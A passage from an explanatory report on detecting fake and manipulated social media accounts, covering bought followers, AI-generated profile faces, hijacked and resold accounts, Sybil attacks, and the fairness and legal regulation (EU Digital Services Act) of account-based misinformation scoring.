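An operation can also invent an employer. The same OpenAI report describes a Russian group that ran a research centre in Latin America with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They had real names, faces and careers, so they would have passed any identity check. In August, Fortune (2026) examined another think tank, which OpenAI called the "core" of a Russian influence operation. Its website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as contributors. One listed author learned about this from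 Fortune, and at least two others had died before the institute existed. A link to a staff page can support the word "physician" in a bio only if somebody has also checked the institution.

### Generated faces

A reverse image search may expose an operator who copies a stranger's photograph, but it can't find an original for a computer-generated face. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, collected nearly 15 million profile pictures from accounts that tweeted between 7 and 15 March 2023. Their classifier identified 7,723 (0.052%) as generated. Accounts with generated faces tended to be newer and have fewer followers, and Twitter suspended them more often. Many posted about giveaways, cryptocurrency or pornography, but some discussed the war in Ukraine, vaccines or elections.

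In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) estimated that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active Twitter users had an AI-generated face as their profile picture in June 2023, or around 10,000 daily active accounts. The study covered only faces from one family of image generators, so it probably missed others. The figures also predate much better generators and may be far too low for 2026.

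Finding such rare accounts requires a very low false-alarm rate. Ricker and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of the pictures they flagged, about 108, were real photographs. A false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 15,000 people, nearly twice the number of accounts they identified.

Yang and colleagues also examined 1,420 accounts with generated faces in detail. The largest group, 1,066 accounts that all promoted the same few users, averaged ten followers and 15 tweets. The others averaged 68 followers and 509 tweets. The operators had faked the parts of a profile that are easy to fake (the name, face and description) but had mostly done little to build up followers or a posting history. Only 55 accounts had the paid badge, possibly because of its price.

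The sample includes only accounts that somebody had noticed, and a fake with 5,000 followers and three years of ordinary posts is less likely to attract attention. Account age and follower counts may therefore not be enough to expose a fake profile. By December 2023, Twitter had suspended every account in the largest group but only 14.9% of the others.

### Bought followers

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission settled its first case against a seller of fake social media influence, a company called Devumi that had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. Its customers included actors, athletes and musicians who wanted to look popular, as well as investment professionals, law firm partners and motivational speakers who wanted to look credible to clients.

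The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan repeated the figure of 58,000 purchases of fake followers in August 2026, in the headline of *سوق الشعبية الوهمية.. 58 ألف عملية شراء لمتابعين مزيفين* (2026). The figure is the FTC's count of orders from one company that closed in 2018, so it is not an estimate of the present market.

Devumi sold hundreds of millions of fake followers to about 200,000 customers, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Company Selling Fake Twitter Followers Permanently Banned* (2019). It reportedly had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, thousands of which used real people's personal details, according to *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019), a summary of the case by the law firm Paul, Weiss. If Devumi sold at least 200 million followers using about 3.5 million accounts, each account followed nearly 60 customers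 on average.

A detector with complete follower lists could find such reuse, because two unrelated people, such as a lawyer in Ohio and a drummer in Leeds, would not normally share 3,000 followers. Shared mistakes can similarly reveal that two accounts are copying. Follower counts alone would not be enough to find the overlap, since they don't show who the followers are.

Followers have remained cheap to buy. In 2019 the NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre in Riga, paid €300 for 5,100 followers, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 3,530 comments. Four weeks later, four in five of these were still online. Three weeks after the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, more than 95% of the reported accounts were still active.

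*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes another such experiment, which the centre ran between September and November 2025. The centre bought over 100,000 fake engagements from more than 30,000 accounts on seven platforms for about €252, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. That is more than twice as many engagements per euro as in 2019, although the mix of purchases may have differed.

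Four weeks after the purchase, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39% and Instagram 22%. At X's rate, a customer who bought 5,000 followers would have about 900 left. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts but left their engagement visible, so the posts still looked popular.

A useful signal of reliability should be worth its cost only to reliable people, but bought followers are worth it mainly to unreliable ones. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) reports that Australians lost $43.4 million to social media scams in the first eight months of 2024, so a fraudster has good reason to spend a few hundred dollars to look established. An honest nurse with 80 followers has little to gain from buying more and would be embarrassed if found out.

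### Follow trains

Some inflated followings contain no fake accounts. In a "follow train", someone posts a long list of like-minded accounts, and readers follow everyone on it, expecting to be followed back. In 2022 Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer published the first systematic study of a large network of these trains, among strongly partisan American accounts on Twitter. The accounts that the trains promoted most heavily gained followers at a median of about six times their previous rate. Many accounts in the network also amplified material from low-credibility and conspiratorial sources.

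A search for bots would not remove most of these followers, because many are real people who chose to follow. The links also look like homophily, and in a sense they are, because the participants share political views. But a participant who follows 2,000 strangers in a week has not judged any of them trustworthy. In a graph model that treats a follow as a sign of trust, the participants would therefore appear as a dense cluster of people vouching for one another.

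One clue is reciprocity. If an account follows 95% of its own followers, it probably built its audience by trading follows. The same pattern is common among schoolfriends with small private accounts, so it is stronger evidence for an account with 30,000 followers than for one with 150.

### Histories built to be spent

Track records are harder to buy in bulk, because someone must first have posted accurately. An operator can also build a record by posting accurately, then exploit the trust it earns. In the 2010s the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran influence operations, created dozens of Twitter accounts that posed as local American news outlets and mostly posted real local news. Twitter closed them before it became clear what the operators meant to do with the trust they had built.

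A detector that had checked all of those posts would have given the accounts excellent scores. The scores would have been accurate about the past but poor predictions, because the operators had chosen the posts to earn them. A score based on a long record also changes slowly, so such an account could have published several falsehoods before its score fell below average.

Reputation normally restrains people because they lose something when they lie. If a good reputation earns its owner an amount v each week and has a probability d of surviving each week, its expected future value is

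value = v × d / (1 − d)

If, for example, an account earns €10 a week and has a 99% chance of surviving each week, its reputation is worth €990 in expected future income. A lie that destroys the account is then unprofitable if it pays €50 but profitable if it pays €2,000. A track record of everyday posts is therefore least reliable just before an election or a market announcement, when a single falsehood may be worth more than the account.

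### Accounts that change hands

Taking over an account history that someone else has built is quicker than building one. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer searched an archive of tweets for accounts that had changed their identity while keeping their followers, a practice they call misleading repurposing. They found more than 100,000 accounts that may have done this. The change was more likely after a period of inactivity and after someone had deleted the account's old tweets. Accounts with many followers were attractive targets, and some had gained those followers through follow-back schemes.

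When an account is sold, its reliability score is based on the previous owner's posts. If a gardening enthusiast posts accurately for six years and then sells the account to someone who promotes a fake cancer cure, the buyer starts with that record.

Changing how the detector identifies accounts replaces one problem with another. Twitter gave each account a permanent number and a username that its owner could change. If the detector attaches the score to the number, anyone who buys the account inherits its record. If it attaches the score to the username, an owner with a bad record can escape it by choosing a new name, and a stranger who later registers the abandoned name inherits that record. A detector that recalculates scores from still-visible posts will also miss falsehoods the owner has deleted.

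### Hijacked accounts

If an account's security is weak, a hijacker can take it over without spending money or waiting. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the American news agency Associated Press (AP) and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by more than 140 points within minutes, then recovered when AP and the White House denied the report.

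The score failed because hijackers had written the post, while AP itself was as reliable that afternoon as it had been in the morning. A low error rate can also mislead when the claim is extraordinary. Suppose, for illustration, that only 0.2% of AP's posts are false, but that in ten million posts the agency correctly reports such an attack once and hijackers invent one once. A post announcing the attack would then have an even chance of being false.

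Other accounts could have helped check the report, because reporters work inside the White House and explosions there would probably have produced many independent posts almost at once. The absence of such posts was evidence against the report, unlike the silence of people in Iloca who were asleep when the sea came in.

The hijacking of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) X account was harder to spot. On 9 January 2024 someone used the account to announce that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Investors expected such a decision that week, and no independent witness could confirm or refute the post because the SEC was the authority on the subject. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC said the announcement was false. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

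A detector that compared the claim with background news would have rated it plausible, and one that relied on the account even more so. The best check was the SEC's own website, which carried no such decision. This is a good reason to consult a second official channel before accepting an important announcement, however good the account's record.

### Are graph detectors hard to attack?

In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023), Wang, Dou and colleagues overturned graph detectors' verdicts in simulations by using accounts with good histories. Stories with few sharers are the easiest targets because each account makes up a larger part of the evidence.

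This weakens, but doesn't refute, Monti and colleagues' conjecture that detectors based on how stories spread are hard to attack. Wang and colleagues tested graphs that link accounts to the stories they share. They left out graphs of a story's path from user to user, like the one Monti and colleagues used, because they thought an attack would need so many accounts that simple checks would reveal it. Both groups gave much the same reason for confidence in that design, and neither tested it.

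New accounts are cheap, so a detector gains little protection by forcing an attacker to use many of them. Accounts with long, clean histories cost more, but an attacker needs fewer of them when a story has barely begun to spread. The detector of Monti and colleagues may therefore be fairly hard to fool once a story has thousands of sharers, but much easier to fool in the first minutes, when a correct warning would do the most good.

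### One person, many accounts

Computer scientists call the use of many identities by one person a Sybil attack. In 2002 John Douceur proved that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions. The system can test whether each participant has some scarce resource, such as computing power. But someone with r times as much of it as the honest participant who has the least can pass the test under about r identities. Making the test harder would exclude that honest participant before it stopped the attacker.

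As central authorities, social media companies could in principle check passports and allow one account per person. Most instead ask for a code sent to a phone number, which is a resource test. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked the daily price of buying that code from someone else, for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table shows average prices over the year to July 2025 and how many verifications $1,000 would buy.

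| Country | Price per verification | Verifications for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 203 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 309 |
| United States | $0.26 | 3,846 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 10,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 12,500 |

Some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%. The accounts also start with no followers or history, so the prices don't include the cost of making them convincing.

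The differences between countries suggest that policy can raise the price of verification. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. The price also depends on whether other users can see an account's phone number. Verification cost an average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, where the number is visible, compared with $0.10 on X. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another.

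New accounts are easy to open, so people can also escape a bad record. Under the smoothing formula used earlier, an account with 30 false posts out of 100 has a score of 25.8%, but its owner can open a new one and start again at 5%. A bad record therefore restrains only people who don't want to lose their followers. Operators can get around bans in a similar way. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that a probably Iranian operation, first disrupted by the company the previous August, was again producing comments for X accounts that posed as residents of the countries they discussed.

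Friedman and Resnick concluded in 2001 that when people can easily create new identities, a community has to make newcomers earn trust, because otherwise anyone could misbehave and start again without consequence. This is an argument against treating accounts with no track record as neutral. However, it means that honest newcomers, including the witness in Iloca, are distrusted because of what returning offenders might do.

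### Trust that starts from vetted accounts

A platform can try to find fake accounts from their connections instead of testing each one. SybilRank, which Cao and colleagues published in 2012, does this on networks where both people must agree to a friendship:

1. Employees choose some accounts that they have checked by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among them.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends.
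3. The program stops after a small number of rounds, before trust has had time to spread evenly through the whole network.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popularity alone doesn't help.
5. Employees examine the accounts with the least trust.

The method assumes that fake accounts can befriend each other freely but find it hard to befriend real people. For example, a network might have a million real users and 10,000 fakes, each with about 100 friends, but only 100 friendships between the two groups. Once trust has spread among the real users, about one millionth of it crosses to the fakes in each round. After 20 rounds, the average real user has about 500 times as much trust as the average fake.

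If each fake instead persuades ten real people to become its friends, 100,000 friendships join the groups. After 20 rounds, the average fake then has about 88% as much trust as a real user, and the ranking is nearly useless. (These figures are illustrative and assume that the vetted accounts are well spread out.)

On Tuenti, then a large Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious turned out to be fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that employees inspected after user complaints. SybilRank would probably do worse on X, where following someone needs no consent and, as follow trains show, many real people follow strangers back. It also measures authenticity rather than reliability, so a real person with many real friends gets plenty of trust even if everything they post about vaccines is false.

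### Shorter memories and change alerts

Giving old posts less weight limits how much reputation a deceiver can build up. If each post's weight halves every fortnight and fact-checkers approve 25 of an account's posts per fortnight, its correct posts can never count for more than 50 posts. With the same imaginary record of 20 posts as before, three false posts in quick succession would then make the account look worse than average. If old posts kept their full weight, an account with 200 correct posts would look worse than average only after eleven false ones.

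Honest accounts lose their stored reputation too, so someone who has been right for ten years looks almost the same as someone who has been right for two months. If correct posts lost weight faster than false ones, accounts with bad records couldn't recover by staying quiet, but an honest mistake would do lasting damage. None of this would have stopped the AP hijackers, who needed only one post.

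Alerts are better suited to accounts that change hands. A detector can compare each profile with its earlier versions and look for simultaneous changes of name, picture, language and subject, especially after a long silence. However, an account's owner may also change these details after marrying, changing jobs or moving abroad. In a hypothetical case where one account in 10,000 changes hands each month, and the detector flags 90% of these but also 1% of the rest, fewer than 1% of alerts would be correct.

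An alert should therefore be a reason to stop relying on the old record and treat the account as new until someone has checked more of its posts, but not evidence that a post is false. An honest person whose account triggers an alert still loses a reputation that may have taken years to earn. Alerts also do not detect a hijacker who leaves the profile unchanged. Signs such as a login from an unfamiliar device may reveal the hijacker, but usually only the platform can see them.

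### Proving that a human is there

In October 2026 X introduced a "liveness check" for accounts whose activity suggests automation. The owner must submit a selfie video or use a phone's face or fingerprint recognition (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let people pass by waving a hand in front of the camera.

The check raises the cost of running thousands of automated accounts, because a person has to attend to each suspected account. The increase may be small. If a check takes a minute and a worker earns $6 an hour, it adds ten cents, which would double the average price of an X verification. Repeating the checks often would cost attackers more, but it would also inconvenience honest users more.

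Passing the check shows that a human is present, but not that the person is honest or lives where the profile says. The people behind the Hoskins account could have passed it, and so could the researchers in Latin America who didn't know they were working for Russians. A hand wave also doesn't show that the account still belongs to the same person.

Stronger identity checks would make it harder to create many accounts, but they would also reduce anonymity, which some honest people need. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, distinguish pretending to be someone else from concealing one's identity, which can be necessary and legitimate, for example under a totalitarian regime. The Hoskins profile made a false claim about who was writing, which an anonymous account with an empty bio does not do. A detector that treats both as unverified misses this difference.

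### Publishing the weights or hiding them

Imitation can make a signal useless even when most false posts still lack it. Suppose 40% of true posts and 10% of false ones come from accounts with a large following, so that a large following divides the odds that a post is false by four. If a third of the false posts that lacked a large following now come from accounts that have bought one, the share is 40% in both groups, and a large following no longer helps tell them apart. If still more false posts come from such accounts, a large following becomes a sign that a post is false.

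Publishing a detector's weights helps deceivers make accounts look reliable faster, because it shows them which signal lowers suspicion most per euro. If going from 50 to 5,000 followers lowers the suspicion score as much as two years of accurate posts, a deceiver has little reason to spend two years posting accurately. Honest people might also respond to the published weights by collecting followers or avoiding difficult subjects to keep their scores low.

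Secrecy about how a detector works also makes its mistakes harder to correct. People whose posts a platform has restricted can't argue that the detector misread their registration date if they don't know that it used the date. Independent researchers can't easily check the weights for errors either. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to, because an organised group can vary the profiles of hundreds of cheap accounts and see which posts the platform suppresses, a test that an ordinary user with one account can't run.

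A compromise is to show users the facts that counted against them and let them correct mistakes, without publishing exactly how much each signal counts. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content. Such explanations still reveal some information about how the scoring works, so an operator should prefer signals that do little harm when people produce them just to raise their scores. For example, a record of accurate posts is a better signal than a follower count, because someone who posts 200 accurate reports to earn a good score still informs readers, while someone who buys 5,000 followers does not.

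An operator can also limit how far a good account lowers suspicion. Take a post whose content makes falsehood 50 times as likely, on a platform where 5% of posts are false. If the account's record alone puts the chance of falsehood at 0.2%, combining the two gives a 9% chance that the post is false. If the operator lets the record divide the odds of falsehood by at most four, the chance is 40%, which is high enough to send the post to a human reviewer. Reviewers would spend more time on true posts from good accounts. But the operator could publish the limit without much risk, because a deceiver who knows it still can't get around it by making an account look more reliable.

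## Who is wrongly doubted and who is wrongly trusted

A limit on how far a good record lowers suspicion does nothing for an honest person whose account raises it. Take two accounts that post the same true sentence, "The coast road is closed at the bridge". One has posted for nine years and has 8,000 followers. The other opened last week and has 11. From the words alone, a detector puts the chance that the sentence is false at 30%. The older account's history divides the odds by three, and the new account's lack of history multiplies them by three, which gives 12.5% and 56%. With a threshold of 50%, the detector flags only the new account. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative.)

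Across a platform, such errors keep affecting the same people. Suppose users write 10,000 true posts in a day, 1,000 of them from new accounts, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of the new accounts' true posts and 3% of the rest. New accounts get 150 wrongful flags and everyone else gets 270. New accounts wrote 10% of the true posts but received about 36% of the wrongful flags. An operator who looked only at the overall rate of 4.2% might be satisfied and miss this disparity.

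A wrongful flag also makes another more likely. If the account's track record counts the flagged post as false, the smoothed score used earlier rises from 5% to 9.5%.

The same arithmetic makes an established account's false posts look more credible. If the wording of a post suggests a 60% chance that it is false, the history of the nine-year-old account lowers that to 33%, so a false post passes and 8,000 people may see it.

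Reputable institutions can also publish false claims. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, give the example of The New York Times, which reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and in 2004 acknowledged failings in how it had handled its sources. A detector that relied on the newspaper's record, or retrieved its articles as evidence, would have accepted the claim. It might also have marked a sceptic's correct post as false, which would have damaged the sceptic's track record.

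### Why equal treatment has more than one meaning

An operator could try to remove the disparity by making the detector's error rates the same for new and established accounts. If new accounts post more falsehoods, this creates a different inequality. In the table, 20% of new accounts' posts and 4% of established accounts' posts are false, and the detector catches 80% of the false posts in both groups.

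| | New accounts | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal error rates** | | |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 3% | 3% |
| Flags that are correct | 87% | 53% |
| **Equally reliable flags** | | |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 3% | 0.5% |
| Flags that are correct | 87% | 87% |

With equal error rates, nearly half of the flags on established accounts are mistakes. To make a flag equally reliable for both groups, the detector has to flag true posts from new accounts six times as often as true posts from established ones. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows why. For a group with base rate p,

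false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If a detector has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it makes no wrongful flags. Better engineering can reduce this difference but can't eliminate it.

A detector's operator has to decide whose interests matter most in each case. Neumann and colleagues distinguish four groups of people affected by the decision. Authors have an interest in being heard, and wrongful flags that fall mainly on one group of authors deny its members an equal chance to take part. Readers have an interest in good information, and suffer when the detector misses falsehoods or hides true posts. The people a post describes can suffer more than either. In one case the paper cites, false rumours on WhatsApp led a mob to murder the people they were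 about. The fourth group is people who supply evidence, such as users who report a post, and a system wrongs them when it unfairly discounts what they know.

The false positive rate is the figure that matters to an honest newcomer, while a moderator deciding whether to trust a flag needs to know the precision. Publishing only one of these figures would hide problems that are visible in the other.

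### Judgement by association

Many people would object to the flag on the new account even if its probability were perfectly accurate. Their objection has four premises:

1. The detector doubts the post because of something the author shares with other people, such as a recent registration date.
2. That fact shows how often those people post falsehoods, and reveals nothing about what this author has done.
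3. It is unfair to make someone bear a cost because of what similar people do.
4. A flag is a cost.

Judging an author by profile fields or follower networks means comparing them with similar people. A track record instead consists of the author's own posts, though not the one being judged.

Philosophers of law have long debated whether such comparisons are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces one standard example, the gatecrasher, to Cohen in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a case against a spectator on that figure alone, because they could then also win against all 499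 people who paid.

Several explanations of what is wrong in the rodeo case also apply to accounts. Dahlman argues that a verdict based on bare statistics gives nobody an extra reason to obey the law, because it treats those who obeyed and those who didn't alike. Similarly, a detector that doubts every new account gives newcomers no extra reason to be accurate. The choice of comparison group can also be arbitrary. The person who posted about the coast road has an account less than two weeks old but perhaps also lives beside the bridge, and those two groups of users may have very different error rates.

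A court might also refuse to rule because there is so little evidence. In the rodeo case, no more can be found. A detector can usually search for a notice from the roads department, so relying on the registration date alone is harder to justify.

Others think the discomfort with statistics is itself a bias. Eyewitnesses make mistakes, and trusting one also means placing that person in a class, such as people who had a clear view. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that refusing to rely on statistics can do a serious injustice to the person who was harmed. In a Californian case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several companies had sold the same cancer-causing drug, and nobody could tell whose product had harmed the claimant. The court based liability on market share, since otherwise she might have received nothing.

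Someone who follows false medical advice has a similar complaint against a platform that could have caught the post by considering the account behind it. The comparison with the drug companies is imperfect, though, because all of them had sold the harmful drug, while most people with new accounts have done nothing wrong.

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in which a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker too little credibility. This wrongs the speaker as a person who knows things. Neumann and colleagues use the broader idea of an "unfair deficit of credibility" and apply it mainly to people who supply evidence about a post. An eyewitness on social media is often both the author of a post and the best source of evidence for it.

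Software can carry this kind of prejudice without anyone intending it. One example is the model described earlier that doubts speakers of a language because fact-checkers in that language publish mostly "false" verdicts. Those speakers can't change the model's weights by being accurate. (The effects of occupation and gender on language models, though mostly small, raise a similar concern.)

The case is harder when the weight given to an account's newness is accurate for new accounts as a group. One honest newcomer who is wrongly flagged may simply be unlucky. But the operator knows in advance that honest newcomers will get far more than their share of wrongful flags, so it is difficult to dismiss these errors as bad luck.

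### Is a lower ranking a punishment?

Defenders of account signals can reply that ranking a post lower is not a conviction. Courts take away people's money or liberty, whereas a feed has to put some posts above others, and nobody is entitled to the top. On this view, the evidence an action requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting against a true post does harm w and failing to act against a false one does harm m, acting causes less expected harm when the probability of falsehood is above

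w / (w + m)

If holding back a true post for ten minutes is a quarter as bad as letting a false one spread, it makes sense to hold back posts that are more than 20% likely to be false. The threshold for suspending a user is a 95% chance that they are dishonest if suspending an honest user is 20 times as bad as leaving a dishonest one alone.

The reply works best for reduced reach, as long as the reduction is small and brief. An hour's delay matters little for a restaurant review but a lot for a flood warning, and hiding the warning until the next day is about as bad as deleting it. Reduced reach can also perpetuate itself. If fewer people see an account's posts, it gains followers more slowly, and the detector may then treat its small following as another reason for doubt.

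A warning label marks a post as misleading. Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that such labels make posts less credible, and note that repeated labels may damage an author's reputation among people the author knows. An account's registration date can't justify such a label. If an account is six days old, the platform could instead show readers the account's age, which is accurate whether or not the post is misleading.

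Suspension is much like a punishment, because it blocks the owner's true posts along with the false ones and prevents them from replying on the platform. The gatecrasher objection therefore applies fully, and a platform that suspends people for misinformation should base the decision on what they posted, never on their follower count or connections.

### When one political side receives more penalties

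A rule that ignores politics and considers only people's own posts can still affect political groups very differently. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who posts five false stories in a year. If supporters of one party average one false story a year, supporters of another average four, and individuals differ only by chance, the rule suspends about 0.4% of the first party's supporters and 37% of the second's. The second party's supporters are about a hundred times as likely to be suspended, though they post only four times as many false stories on average.

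*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that compared Twitter suspensions with users' sharing behaviour. Mosleh and four colleagues sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half using #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

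The researchers then looked at the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Critics had objected that earlier studies relied on professional fact-checkers, who might be biased against conservatives, so the researchers collected trustworthiness ratings for 60 news sites from both eight fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of lay people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, also showed an association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

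Balanced panels answer the charge that fact-checkers' politics produced the result well, though their members could still share other mistakes. Neumann and colleagues point out that the evidence for such panels comes largely from American political claims, so the panels may work less well on subjects the raters know little about.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes, which require agreement between raters who usually disagree, instead of fact-checkers or site ratings. Among posts whose notes were rated helpful, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats. In a random sample of English-language posts, more came from Democrats than from Republicans, so the difference was not due to Republicans posting more overall.

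Politicians show a similar difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that 11.3% of the links Republican politicians shared in 2020–2022 went to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.3% of Democrats' links. The Republican figure had been 5.9% in 2016–2018, so a detector that had learned from those years how much weight to give a politician's party would soon have been out of date.

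Mosleh and colleagues say that the gap in suspensions is not evidence of bias, but also that their analysis doesn't rule bias out. The people in the sample were unusually political and don't represent Americans in general. Platforms also suspend accounts for spam and threats, so some of the suspensions may have had nothing to do with misinformation.

The close match between the two ratios, 4.4 for suspensions and about 4 for low-quality links, does not show that Twitter was fair, because a neutral rule can produce almost any ratio. In the earlier example, suspending people after one false story instead of five would remove 63% of one party's supporters and 98% of the other's.

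The competing view is that an unequal outcome still calls for scrutiny, because a difference in behaviour can exist alongside biased enforcement. At the *Nature* study's rates, 1,000 accounts in each group would mean 196 suspensions on one side and 45 on the other. Those totals could arise if every suspended user had broken the rules, or if 40 of the 196 and two of the 45 had done nothing wrong. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check individual decisions and compare how often the platform acted against acceptable posts from each side. Neumann and colleagues' framework calls for this comparison, which is compatible with Mosleh's findings.

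Trying to equalise the totals could make matters worse. Neumann and colleagues cite a report that Facebook responded to complaints of bias by relaxing some of its standards, so that posts it would previously have flagged stayed up unlabelled. They argue that reducing scrutiny of conservative sources exposes conservative readers to more misinformation.

*Analyzing COVID-19 disinformation on Twitter using the hashtags #scamdemic and #plandemic* found that Twitter suspended 21.6% of the people who used either hashtag in 2020. It suspended Black users disproportionately often, and private individuals more often than organisations. These disparities are a reason to investigate, because the rates alone can't show whether these groups posted worse material or Twitter treated them more harshly.

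### Guessing someone's age, politics or personality

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Twitter profiles have no field for race or party, so researchers often infer them, and the results can depend on the method. Renault and colleagues estimated politics partly from the accounts people followed. Republicans had 1.7 times as many posts with helpful notes as Democrats under one method and 2.1 times as many under another. The study's main figure of 2.3 came from combining both methods with estimates a language model made from people's posts.

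Wrong guesses about people's groups can also hide unfairness. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 15% and 3%, and an auditor assigns people to the right group 80% of the time. If the auditor's mistakes are random, the measured rates will be 12.6% and 5.4%, so the gap will appear to be 7.2 percentage points instead of 12.

The risk to individuals is greater when a detector uses guessed traits, such as age, to judge their posts. A model that has learned that older people share more false stories might estimate from vocabulary that a 30-year-old who writes about family history is 70. It could then rate their vaccine posts as less credible. The user can't correct the error because the profile doesn't show the estimated age. Even if the user were 70, the detector would still be judging them by other people's behaviour.

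A correct guess about someone's politics can put them in danger if it reaches a hostile government or employer. A personality score is hard to dispute because no document proves that a person is conscientious. Neumann and colleagues warn that inferring gender can harm transgender people.

Removing an inferred trait from the model may not solve the problem, because the model may still have access to the posts and follow lists that revealed it. It would be safer to use inferred traits only to compare error rates across large groups, not to make decisions about individual posts.

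EU law already limits the use of such guesses in advertising. The Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, bans platforms from targeting adverts through profiling based on especially sensitive data, including political opinions, religion and health. The ban doesn't cover moderation, although the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts the use of such data.

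### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a post for being illegal or against its terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal and suspension. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation in the decision, and the ways to challenge it.

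In a Dutch case, X restricted a whole account with a large following because of one mistaken judgement about a post. In 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X, criticised a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him that they had trouble finding his account. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) recounts that X first sent him a general policy statement, and that its lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024. By then X had decided that the post didn't break its rules, according to an English version of the judgment from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024).

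In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X should have told a user why it removed his account from search suggestions, without waiting for him to ask. X had argued that the removal didn't require an explanation. The user received $1.87, a share of his subscription fee. Leerssen points out that users can test whether a search finds their account, but will find it much harder to prove that a platform has quietly shown their posts to fewer people.

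Mekić also used the GDPR to ask what data X held about him. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). X had blacked out large parts of its internal moderation notes, claiming they were trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the court rejected most of these redactions, including the redaction of advertising labels that reflected only "a level of reliability". X could keep the exact times of automated actions secret, because bot operators might exploit them. The ruling suggests that a platform can show people what it has recorded about them without revealing how its whole system works.

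The Act also lets users appeal a decision to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so software alone can't decide it. Users can then go to a certified outside body, which charges them little or nothing, but its decisions aren't binding. It normally has up to 90 days to decide, which is reasonable for a suspension but too slow to help when the post is a flood warning. Small companies are mostly exempt from these duties.

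The duty to give reasons may have a gap. Article 17 applies when a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. A ranking system that shows all new accounts' posts to fewer people, without finding that any of them broke a rule, may fall outside that wording. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main criteria behind their recommendations, so account age should be listed if it matters much. But an author can't learn from a general list why a particular post had so few readers.

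Article 23 comes closest to regulating track records. It requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a warning. Before doing so, a platform must consider at least:

- how many such items the person posted in a given period
- what share of their posts these items made up
- how serious the items and their consequences were
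- what the person intended, if the platform can tell.

Most misinformation is lawful, so Article 23 doesn't require platforms to suspend people for repeatedly being wrong. Its factors would still improve a misinformation policy. Considering both the number and the share of an account's posts that are false would distinguish a busy account that is occasionally wrong from a quiet one that usually is, and considering intention would distinguish mistakes from fabrication. The Act also requires platforms to apply their own terms proportionately and with regard to freedom of expression, including when they act against lawful falsehoods.

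### Safeguards and what they cost

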